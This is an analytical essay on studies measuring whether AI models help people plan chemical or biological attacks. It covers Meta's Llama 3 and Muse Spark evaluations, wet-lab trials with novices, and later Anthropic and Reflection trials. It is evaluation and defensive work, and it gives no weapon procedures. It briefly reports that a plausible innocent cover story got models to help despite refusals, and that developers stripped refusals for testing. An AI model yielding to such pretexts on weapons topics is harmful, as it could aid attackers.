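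If a planning test overstates how useful models are, Meta's finding of no significant uplift is all the more reassuring. The bigger worry is that the test understates their usefulness, because attackers who work for months could get help that the teams never needed. Walsh raised a similar concern about the RAND and OpenAI studies, which he said tested only components of a biological threat and should not be considered conclusive.

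Which error is more likely depends partly on how much of laboratory work people can learn from words, and specialists disagree about that.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

*Tacit knowledge* is skill that people learn by practice and can't easily put into words. An experienced baker can feel when dough is ready but may struggle to explain how. If tacit knowledge is the main barrier to making a biological weapon, a chatbot that produces text can't do much to remove it.

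Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, argues that the need for hands-on knowledge is a major barrier. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she describes how a Soviet facility in Kazakhstan tried to produce an anthrax weapon that a Russian institute had designed. The staff had extensive written protocols and samples but could not make the weapon until scientists from the institute came to work alongside them. They then needed three more years of experiments to adapt the process to the site. Production took five years, and the final weapon differed from the original.

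In her account, some of this knowledge is shared know-how that a team develops. No single member has all of it, and it tends to disappear when the team splits up. How an organisation divides its work can also help or hinder learning. A secret group usually starts with little expertise, and its need to avoid detection makes learning harder. Each stage also calls for different skills, and an error at one stage can ruin the work of the others. Meta's scenarios covered several stages, but the teams never had to make the stages work together.

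The Soviet case is good evidence that documents may not be enough even for a professional staff. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, because a chatbot, unlike a document, can answer questions about a failed experiment. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that users without basic skills can't tell whether the answers are right, and that even correct instructions don't provide the skill needed to carry them out. The case also concerns production for a state weapons programme, which may be more demanding than production for a small attack.

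Brent and McKelvey (2025) take the opposite view. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, they argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They break practical know-how down into separate capabilities and argue that a model can give guidance on each in words. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post about the paper, points out that, by their definition, knowledge is no longer tacit once someone can put it into words.

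Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb for his 2011 attack. He had no formal scientific training, but he learned from material on the internet, dealt with unexpected problems, and kept detailed notes. They consider his work more complex than the laboratory manipulations researchers use with animal viruses.

They then questioned three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) about a virology task they had chosen as a test case. They report that the models gave accurate instructions and guidance, and conclude that such models can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. According to the blog post, they also found that a plausible innocent explanation could get a model to help. If so, a team with the released chat model might have been able to get past some of its refusals. A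 Belfer Center report also says that language models can help users replace knowledge that used to take decades of experience to acquire.

Brent and McKelvey make a reasonable case against assuming that the need for tacit knowledge guarantees safety, but their evidence about uplift is much weaker. Breivik made his explosive without a chatbot, which suggests that the internet may already supply many of the necessary instructions, leaving less for a model to add. His is also a single successful case, and people who tried something similar and gave up are much less likely to become case studies. Making an explosive also differs from growing a pathogen because it doesn't require keeping anything alive.

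The conversations with the models had no control group that tried to gather the same guidance with a search engine, and no novice tried to follow the guidance in a laboratory. The conversations therefore show what guidance a model can give someone who can judge the answers, as did the direct questions that Gopal and colleagues put to their retrained Llama 2. The conversations don't contradict Meta's result, because Llama 3 could have given accurate guidance while the internet-only teams found equally good guidance elsewhere.

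In the June 2025 version of their paper, Brent and McKelvey also complain that existing benchmarks do not account for how AI can help people who already have relevant skills. This complaint applies less to Meta's study, which included moderate-skill teams.

The research group Epoch AI reviewed how eight AI companies tested for biological risk. In that review, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) cite the Llama 3 study as an example of a text-based trial that doesn't capture *somatic* tacit knowledge, the physical skill that comes from doing an experiment. But they suspect that sceptics overstate the importance of this skill, since expert virologists don't seem to rank the lack of it far above other obstacles.

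Access to a suitable laboratory is one of those other obstacles. A laboratory is expensive to equip and hard to assemble without attracting attention, and Ho and Berg found that company tests barely covered access to one. A group could do well in Meta's exercise without owning any equipment. But many people already have access to laboratories, so this obstacle does not stop everyone.

Ho and Berg concluded that the companies' tests did not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but did not rule it out either. They thought trials with physical laboratory work were probably needed to answer the sceptics.

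### Novices in a real laboratory

Two groups have since published such trials. Both took place in a *wet lab*, a laboratory where people handle physical biological or chemical material.

The larger one is the eight-week trial by Hong and colleagues at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. A researcher from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, helped run it. According to METR (2026), the reason for the trial was that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model was outscoring 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, but it was unclear whether a novice could turn such answers into successful laboratory work.

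The 153 participants had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They worked alone in an equipped laboratory, in four-hour sessions. They knew the goal of each task but had no protocol, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could make as many attempts as they liked. About half had only the internet, and the rest also had the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety classifiers.

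There were five tasks. Three of them made up the core sequence, which modelled the essential steps for producing a virus.

| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Completed the cell culture task, counting only people who met the attendance requirement | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 0.025 |

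The AI group did slightly worse on the core sequence, but so few people finished it that the result is weak evidence about whether AI helped. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the actual rate in the internet-only group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

After the trial, the researchers used one statistical model to combine the data from all five tasks. They estimated that AI access makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The most likely interpretation is a modest benefit, but the interval includes both a moderate handicap and a large improvement. Participants with AI also got further on average. A larger share of them succeeded at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked than of participants without AI.

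The details show how a planning test could overstate uplift. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for a cloning task they often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than the others, but they were no more likely to request the right ones. In a written plan, those early requests would have looked like progress unless the graders checked every item.

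Other details suggest that testing written plans understates how much AI helps. Participants with AI completed the cell culture task about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. A six-hour exercise can't measure that kind of benefit. Both groups also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Watching someone perform a technique may teach things that text can't, and the control group had the same videos.

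On computer-based biology tasks, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that AI access raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The tasks and participants differed, but the results suggest that much of the help a model gives on paper doesn't carry over to lab work.

The trial gives Meta limited, indirect support. If much more capable models than Llama 3 gave novices only modest help over eight weeks, Llama 3 probably would not have transformed what novices could do. But the trial recruited only novices and covered only biology, while Meta also had to consider chemical weapons. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, which real attackers would have to find for themselves. They also simplified some tasks and did not ask participants to carry them out as one continuous project.

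The Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico ran a much smaller pilot, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (December 2025). Ten employees without wet-lab experience attempted a common three-day procedure. Five used only the internet, and five also had OpenAI's ChatGPT o1. On the first attempt, one person in the internet group and three in the AI group finished. After a second attempt, the totals rose to three and four. Laboratory analysis then confirmed the intended product for two people in the internet group and three in the AI group.

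The researchers were right not to draw a statistical conclusion. If seven out of ten people finish and the model makes no difference, there is still a 50% chance that at least four of the seven will be in the AI group. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which may have narrowed the gap between the groups.

The researchers' observations are the more useful part of the pilot. In an earlier round, they tried a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice. It repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. An error like that can stop a novice, but it would seldom appear in an attack plan, and a grader who did not know the machine could not catch it.

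The Los Alamos team argues that uplift studies should give up formal hypothesis testing and instead record in detail where people succeed and what mistakes they make. That makes sense for learning how models help, but it is less useful to a company deciding whether to publish a model, because the decision depends on the size of the uplift. Meta could have done both, for instance by summarising what its LLM teams asked and how often Llama 3 misled them.

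The team also recommends tasks that almost nobody can finish without AI, so that a high baseline doesn't hide any uplift. Active Site's trial shows how this can produce a floor effect. The Los Alamos researchers address this by splitting a procedure into segments and letting people attempt each one even if they failed the one before.

Some laboratory evidence is stronger. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* covers a report by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. The institute found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write feasible protocols for recreating a virus with AI models as with the internet alone. Its internal studies also found that novices with a language model could succeed at hard wet-lab tasks. The fivefold figure is for writing protocols, so it doesn't conflict with the smaller effects Active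 Site found in lab work, but it does show that a study of written work can find a large uplift.

### Meta's bottleneck tasks

By 2026, Meta was measuring the risk differently. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, lists no trial with human participants among its chemical and biological tests. The report covers a model that powers the Meta AI assistant and whose weights, unlike Llama 3's, were not available to users.

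Muse Spark did well on general science tests. It scored 49.7% on questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, while Ho and Berg cite an average of 22.1% for expert virologists answering questions in their own areas with internet access. Meta thought such scores were hard to interpret, because the same knowledge is used in ordinary research and nobody knows what score would indicate that a real attack is feasible. It therefore worked with the British AI company Faculty and outside specialists to build 44 tasks around the bottlenecks.

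Fifteen tasks covered chemical threats, sixteen covered biological threats, and thirteen covered the operational side of an attack, such as planning and avoiding detection. Meta chose tasks that were important for getting past a bottleneck and that a model might plausibly help with. It also favoured tasks that recur across many kinds of attack and that existing models could not do.

Meta tested a helpful-only version of Muse Spark, which answered alone. This version still refused some requests, so Meta rewrote its standing instructions to rule out refusals on these topics and discarded any refusals that remained. Experts wrote a scoring guide for each task, and another AI model used it to score up to ten answers per task. Meta labelled a task "possibly enabling" if the answers averaged at least 50% of the points, and "likely enabling" if they averaged at least 70%. It gave the same tasks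 to three open-weight models, which it called A, B and C.

| Tasks on which the model scored at least 50% | Muse Spark | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 13 |
| Biological threats | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 4 of 14 |
| Operational execution | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 8 of 13 | 2 of 6 |

Model C has fewer tasks because Meta left out those it mostly refused. (Meta's text gives Muse Spark's biological result as 53%, but its chart shows 8 of 16, which is 50%.)

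Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark, without safeguards, would contribute substantially to a catastrophic attack, so it rated the unprotected model "high risk" under its own rules. A separate group of specialists reviewed a sample of the tasks and answers and agreed that the model could lower barriers for attackers. Meta then added safeguards, including refusals and monitoring of users, and rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower".

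The results by type of task are directly relevant to the Llama 3 study. Muse Spark, model A and model B each passed all four tasks on attack planning. Of the eleven tasks on producing a biological agent, Muse Spark passed four, model A five and model B two. There were few tasks, and the two sets may not have been equally hard for a person. But if the pattern is real, planning is among the easiest things for a model to help with, and much of the difficulty of an attack would remain even with a better plan.

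### What Meta gained and lost by leaving people out

Testing the model alone has advantages. A six-hour exercise can cover only a few scenarios, whereas Meta could ask about dozens of separate obstacles and repeat each question. It did not have to worry about participants who used the model badly or secretly opened another chatbot. Meta also reported far more than it had in 2024, including which version of the model answered, what score counted as a pass and how many tasks the model passed.

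Meta's scores are probably too low in one respect, because the model had no internet access or other tools. Meta ran the tasks on isolated computers for security reasons. It calls the results a lower bound and expects a model with such tools to do significantly better. The teams in the Llama 3 study had web search and a library of papers, which made that study more realistic in this way.

The tasks' main weakness compared with the Llama 3 study is that they have no control group. An answer scores the same whether or not a person could have found the information with a search engine, so the tasks measure what a model can supply rather than uplift in the Llama 3 study's sense. The comparison with open-weight models partly makes up for this. Model A, which anyone could already download, passed 29 of the 44 tasks, and Muse Spark passed 30. This suggests that Muse Spark added little to what determined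 attackers could obtain elsewhere, but it doesn't show that the total danger is low.

The new method also uses no novices, so it doesn't measure the difficulty that Active Site's participants had in getting correct answers from capable models and acting on them. Meta added instructions for the model to write a complete operating procedure. That is the right way to find out what a model can do, but a typical user would get less from the model.

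Expert judgement remains a weak point, as it was in 2024. Meta reports that specialists disagreed about how to design the tasks, how to score them and what score would indicate that an attack was feasible in the real world. The scoring guides originally included "critical failures", errors serious enough to fail an answer regardless of its other merits. Meta left these out of the published results because the experts disagreed so much about how to define them. An answer could therefore earn 70% of the points and still contain a critical failure, the same problem that arises when graders pool the stages of a plan into one score.

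Model A graded all the answers, including its own. Meta used a single grader for consistency, and the scoring guides limited the grader's discretion, but model A might still have given higher marks to answers written in its own style. If so, Muse Spark's true lead over model A is larger than the scores show.

Ho and Berg argue in their review that a poor benchmark score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is ambiguous because tests almost always leave out some real-world difficulties. By that reasoning, Meta's bottleneck tasks are better at showing that a weak model adds little risk than at showing that a strong one is dangerous. Meta interpreted Muse Spark's scores in this way, saying only that it could not rule out the model enabling an attack, and it added safeguards on that basis.

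In 2024, Meta treated the lack of a significant uplift in the Llama 3 study as a reason to judge the risk low. Under the later standard, it would have needed evidence strong enough to rule out a substantial contribution.

Ho and Berg also criticise companies for publishing thresholds without explaining them. Their example is an Anthropic trial in which participants with only internet access scored 25% and the threshold for serious concern was a fivefold improvement, which would require a score of 125%. Meta's thresholds of 50% and 70% are at least possible to reach, but Meta does not show that either corresponds to a real change in what an attacker could do.

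Laboratory trials would not remove all these doubts. Ho and Berg warn that a trial may exaggerate uplift if the task is too simple or the organisers provide the equipment, and underestimate it if participants lack a real attacker's time and determination. Such trials are also slow and costly. The Los Alamos team considers it unrealistic to run one for every new model, and suggests using a few large trials to find where AI helps, then building cheaper tests around those points. Meta's bottleneck tasks resemble those cheaper tests, but Meta chose the bottlenecks by consulting experts rather than by watching people do the work.

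Meta has published at least two further reports on the Muse Spark family. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), from June, covers a version that reasons at greater length. Meta ran only some of the general science tests on it and kept the "high risk" rating for the model without safeguards. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), from July, keeps the same rating for an updated model. It repeats the general tests but refers readers to the April report for the bottleneck tasks. Outside developers can connect Muse Spark 1.1 to their own tools, whereas the April report's results came from a model without tools.

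## Whether the finding carries over to later models

Meta's result comes from people using Llama 3.1 70B and 405B for six hours with the tools of mid-2024. Applying it to another model requires a reason to think that model would help an attacker no more than those two did. Meta published Llama 3.2 and Llama 3.3 within five months of the July release and cited the same uplift testing for both.

### How Meta reused the study

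Llama 3.2, released on 25 September 2024, includes two text models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone. In the model card, *Llama 3.2 1B*, Meta describes them as "smaller and less capable derivatives" of Llama 3.1 and says it determined that the testing of the 70B and 405B models "also applies" to them.

The claim that the finding carries over is easiest to defend for the small models. Meta trained them partly to imitate the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, but they are weaker. On a broad test of knowledge, their chat versions scored 49.3% and 63.4%, compared with 69.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model in the July release. A model that knows less and reasons worse should be less useful for planning an attack.

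This reasoning could fail if the 405B refused most of its teams' requests and a small model answered them, since the small model might then help more despite having less knowledge. But in FAR.AI's tests, the 1B and 3B models also refused almost all openly dangerous questions, and without safeguards they scored well below the 405B.

The original study's uncertainty also applies to later models. If the 405B model gave an uplift that Meta's study was too small to detect, a 3B model could give a somewhat smaller one, also undetected.

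Llama 3.2 also includes models with 11 billion and 90 billion parameters that accept images. Llama 3.1 could not process images, so Meta could not argue from size here. According to Meta's *Llama 3.2 11B Vision*, the company gave the Llama 3.1 language model an *adapter*, a set of extra layers that feed it information from a picture. Several of the published text scores match those of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B to one decimal place, including 73.0% and 86.0% on the same kind of knowledge test. So for someone who only types questions, the vision models are probably about as useful as the models they came from.

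Meta ran "additional targeted evaluations" and judged that image understanding was unlikely to have increased the models' scientific capabilities, but it published no description of these tests and no scores. The judgement is plausible, since the two models got only 23.7% and 33.8% on a hard test of college-level questions presented as images.

The July study can't help settle this. Its teams wrote plans and had no equipment or failed experiments to photograph, and a model that can see would probably be most useful with such photographs. Meta compared the vision models with Llama 3.1 rather than with the internet, so its finding covers what the images added, not the models' total uplift.

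### A retrained model that beats the one Meta tested

Llama 3.3, a 70B chat model released on 6 December 2024, is the hardest case. *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct*, a documentation page for the software library PaddleNLP, reproduces the model's metadata, which list Llama 3.1 70B as the base model. Meta therefore seems to have kept the earlier model's pre-training and redone the post-training. That should leave the model's knowledge mostly unchanged, but it can make the model considerably better at using that knowledge.

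The table shows six of the nine tests for which Meta's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* gives scores.

| Test | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 86.0 | 86.0 | 88.6 |
| General knowledge, harder version | 66.4 | 68.9 | 73.3 |
| Graduate-level science | 48.0 | 50.5 | 49.0 |
| Mathematics | 68.0 | 77.0 | 73.8 |
| Following instructions | 87.5 | 92.1 | 88.6 |
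| Using tools | 77.5 | 77.3 | 81.1 |

Llama 3.3 beat the 405B model in science, mathematics and following instructions, so Meta could not simply say, as it had for the 1B and 3B models, that the new model was weaker than one it had already tested.

The gap in science is only about three questions on a test of 198, and could easily be chance. The gains in mathematics and following instructions are larger, but it isn't obvious how much either matters for planning an attack. On general knowledge, Llama 3.3 is level with the old 70B or between it and the 405B. Llama 3.3 would probably have produced a similar result in the July study, but this is a guess. An inexpensive check would have been to have both models write plans on their own and ask the same experts to grade them.

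In the Llama 3.3 model card, Meta refers to uplift testing of "the Llama 3 family of models". Meta gives no result and does not say whether the testing included Llama 3.3. A reader could easily conclude that it did. The Llama 3.2 1B card is clearer because Meta names the two models it tested.

No card can cover the versions that other people make by retraining. If somebody gave Llama 3.1 extra training on virology papers, as Gopal and colleagues did with Llama 2, the new model could know more about the dangerous subject than the one Meta tested, even if it were worse at everything else. (Llama 4, which followed in April 2025, came with its own disclosures.)

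### Novices with the models of 2025

Later trials with other companies' models have found clear uplift. Zhang and colleagues published the broadest of these in February 2026. Most of the team worked at Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, or at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy. These ten answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with the internet alone, so that each person's results with AI could be compared with their results without it. The other 47 had a scientific or technical background and could program. They did the longer coding tasks, usually one each, either with AI or with the internet alone. People working with AI could use several leading models together,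 including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate than those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The figure is an *odds ratio*, which compares the odds of a correct answer instead of the share of correct answers. If 5% of answers are correct, the odds are 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or 18% correct. That fits the reported rise from about 5% to over 17%, which means novices with AI were about three and a half times as accurate as those without.

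That is a large effect, but more than four in five answers were still wrong. The questions were hard, and many required participants to select every one of several correct options. On a test of virology troubleshooting, for example, participants averaged 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it.

Experts scored 22.2% on the same test, and novices with AI beat them on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible. This result is less impressive because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the study was designed to give the novices plenty of time.

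The novices were also poor judges of their own answers. Those with AI averaged about 45% on answers they said they were completely certain of. Someone relying on such advice for a long project would not know which parts of it were right.

Nearly 90% of the participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. The same may not be true of Meta's teams, because a biology test question looks much more innocent than a request for help with an attack. But the finding suggests that a model can refuse openly dangerous requests and still answer many relevant biology questions.

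### Anthropic's planning trials

Anthropic's trials are closer to Meta's in design. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes several in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The Future of Life Institute reports that the groups had 8 to 10 participants, recruited through two contracting firms, and that Deloitte graded the plans.

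Participants with access to the Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher than the control group. Their plans also had substantially fewer critical failures, which can be missed in an average score. Anthropic calls such written trials imperfect proxies for real attacks because they leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence.

Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards with Opus 4, saying it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. It did not claim that the model was definitely dangerous.

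In a 2025 Anthropic trial, biologists with doctoral-level training who had Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high on a virology protocol as those who had only the internet.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported two further trials in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks. In one, experts wrote a detailed virology protocol. In the other, people with doctorates in biology developed scenarios for a catastrophic attack, and specialists assessed whether the scenarios were feasible. Participants used a helpful-only model with search and research tools. This model came from an earlier stage of training than the released one, but automated tests suggested that its relevant abilities were comparable.

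Secondary accounts of the card describe a statistically significant difference among 33 participants, with average scores of 0.64 with the model and 0.37 with the internet alone. Another summary gives the control group's average in the virology trial as 0.27. These figures may come from different trials, so the exact size of the uplift is uncertain.

Participants in the scenario trial could score higher without producing a workable plan. Anthropic reported that neither the participants nor the model working alone produced a plan without critical shortcomings, whereas experts could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios. In a separate exercise, more than a dozen specialists questioned the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. The median was 2, meaning it would save an expert meaningful time. Nobody gave it a 4, the rating for insights that few people in the world could provide.

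These results also go out of date. By September 2026 Anthropic had released a newer model, which its *System Card* (2026) presents as Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and describes as the company's most capable. Applying the April results to that model would also require an argument, and Anthropic could not argue that it was weaker than the earlier one.

### What the later trials imply about Llama 3

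| Trial | Models | Participants | Task | Result, compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2024 | Llama 3.1 70B and 405B | Low-skill and moderate-skill pairs | Attack plan | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude 4 models, safeguards removed | Contractors, in groups of 8 to 10 | Plan for acquiring a weapon | Much higher scores, fewer critical failures |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Several leading models of 2025 | 57 novices | Questions and computer-based tasks in biology | Over 17% correct, compared with about 5% |
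| Anthropic, 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, helpful-only | People with doctorates and other experts | Virology protocol and attack scenario | 0.64, compared with 0.37, in secondary accounts |

Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, warn against directly comparing uplift estimates from such different kinds of study, so the last column is not good evidence that uplift appeared between 2024 and 2025. The fraction of questions answered correctly and a grade for a written plan have no common scale. Chan and colleagues also expect the benefit to depend on expertise, because people with some training can ask more precise questions and check the answers.

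Later models are more capable. Anthropic reports that within a year Claude went from doing worse than leading experts on a virology troubleshooting test to comfortably beating them. But Anthropic's trials also differed from Meta's study in their participants, tasks, time limits and elicitation. Anthropic removed the safeguards for its trials, while Meta never reported which version of its model its teams used. Some of the difference between the two results could therefore come from refusals.

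None of this shows that Meta's finding was wrong. A model from 2024 may have added little to the internet even if its successors add a lot. The acquisition trials even lend Meta some indirect support, since they show that a written exercise with expert graders can detect a large uplift when there is one. If Llama 3 had helped as much as Opus 4 did, a study of reasonable size would probably have picked it up. (Small trials that do find a difference tend to exaggerate it, so the true benefit of Opus 4 may have been less dramatic.)

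The later trials rule out using the 2024 result as evidence about language models in general. Someone who cites it today to argue that chatbots add nothing to a search engine is relying on results from models that are more than two years old.

Because Meta published the weights, researchers could still test which explanation is right. They could give some people Llama 3.1 405B, others a version with the refusals removed, and others a current model, all with the same tasks and tools. With a closed model, outsiders can run this kind of comparison only while the company keeps the old version available.

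### Beam and the missing internet group

Every comparison in the table uses people without AI as the baseline. When the company Reflection tested Beam, an open-weight model it released in November 2026, the baseline was instead people using Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model that was already available. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a trial with 20 people who had no scientific education and had not studied beyond undergraduate level. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. They had five hours to write a laboratory plan using only their assigned model, and did not know which model it was.

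The grading rubric had 14 weighted items, which made up 80% of the score. The other 20% depended on how far the plan got through the sequence of stages.

| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Participants who scored zero | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined total. The other nine averaged about 1.1. Reflection acknowledged that the difference was not statistically significant but saw slight evidence that Beam was the safer model. It concluded that neither model materially helps novices.

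The trial can't support that conclusion because, like the Llama 2 hackathon, it had no internet-only group. Nobody can tell whether the person who scored 56 would have scored as high without Kimi K3.

Even the comparison between the two models is weak. If one in ten novices would get a high score with Beam, a group of ten would still have no high scorers about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

Refusals are another possible explanation for Beam's lower scores. In a separate test, Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9%. Reflection used a pre-release version of Beam in the trial and does not say how often that version refused. If it refused often, the low scores partly reflect its refusals, a problem that also affects Meta's study.

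Besides asking whether Beam was dangerous, Reflection asked whether releasing it would add to the danger from models that people could already download. It rated the biological risk "Limited", which under its rules means no material change relative to comparable open-weight models. Kimi K3 was a sensible baseline for that comparison.

### How small steps add up

The weakness of this approach is the "boiling frog" problem, which appears only over several releases. In an invented example, people with only the internet average 50 points on a planning test, and people using three successive models average 53, 56 and 59. Each developer compares its model with the best one already available and treats anything under 5 points as negligible, so each 3-point gain is dismissed even though the third model's users score 9 points higher than people with only the internet.

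| Available to the attacker | Average score | Gain over the previous best | Gain over the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 50 | – | – |
| First model | 53 | +3 | +3 |
| Second model | 56 | +3 | +6 |
| Third model | 59 | +3 | +9 |

All three developers can truthfully report a negligible increase, but by the third release an attacker gains 9 points over using the internet alone, nearly twice the increase each developer would have considered important. A developer that kept using the internet alone as its baseline would have noticed the problem at the second model.

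Random variation in scores makes the small steps even harder to detect. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a study with 20 plans per condition has about a 16% chance of detecting a 3-point gain, compared with about 81% for a 9-point gain.

Something like this may already be happening with test scores. Reflection gave Beam and 12 other open-weight models a set of questions about laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. Expert biologists answering within their own fields had a median score below 31%. The models scored between 48.3% and 61%, with Beam at the top. Compared with the other open models, Beam adds almost nothing, but that comparison leaves out how far the whole group scored above the experts.

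### The case for comparing with existing models

There is still a good argument for the newer baseline. Keeping a model private prevents only the danger that the model would have added. If attackers can already download Kimi K3, withholding Reflection's Beam would improve safety very little and would give up the benefits of another open model.

An internet-only control group is also becoming unrealistic, since few people in late 2026 would plan something complicated without asking a chatbot. Comparing a new model against such a group will overstate how much the model adds to what an attacker can already do.

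This argument is strongest when a developer compares overall effects and not just peak ability. A new model can match an old one's best answers and still increase the danger if it is cheaper to run, easier to retrain or less likely to refuse requests. Reflection says Beam needs a quarter to a third of the computing power of many models in its class. A study of ten people with ready access to both models would not show whether that difference matters. The comparison also does not restrain whoever releases the first dangerous model, and every later developer can then cite that model to argue that its own release makes no difference.

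For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a fixed baseline, measuring uplift against what people could achieve with the tools of 2023, when AI models were much weaker. This lets a company track total uplift from one model to the next without treating today's internet as if it contained no AI. But the baseline becomes harder to reproduce each year, as search engines and websites change and people who work the way they did in 2023 become harder to find.

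Developers could use two baselines in one trial by giving one group the internet and no AI, another the best model already available, and a third the new model. Comparing the new model with the internet alone would track how far the danger had grown, and comparing it with the best existing model would show how much of that danger depended on the decision to release. A trial of Beam's size would have needed ten more people for the extra group.
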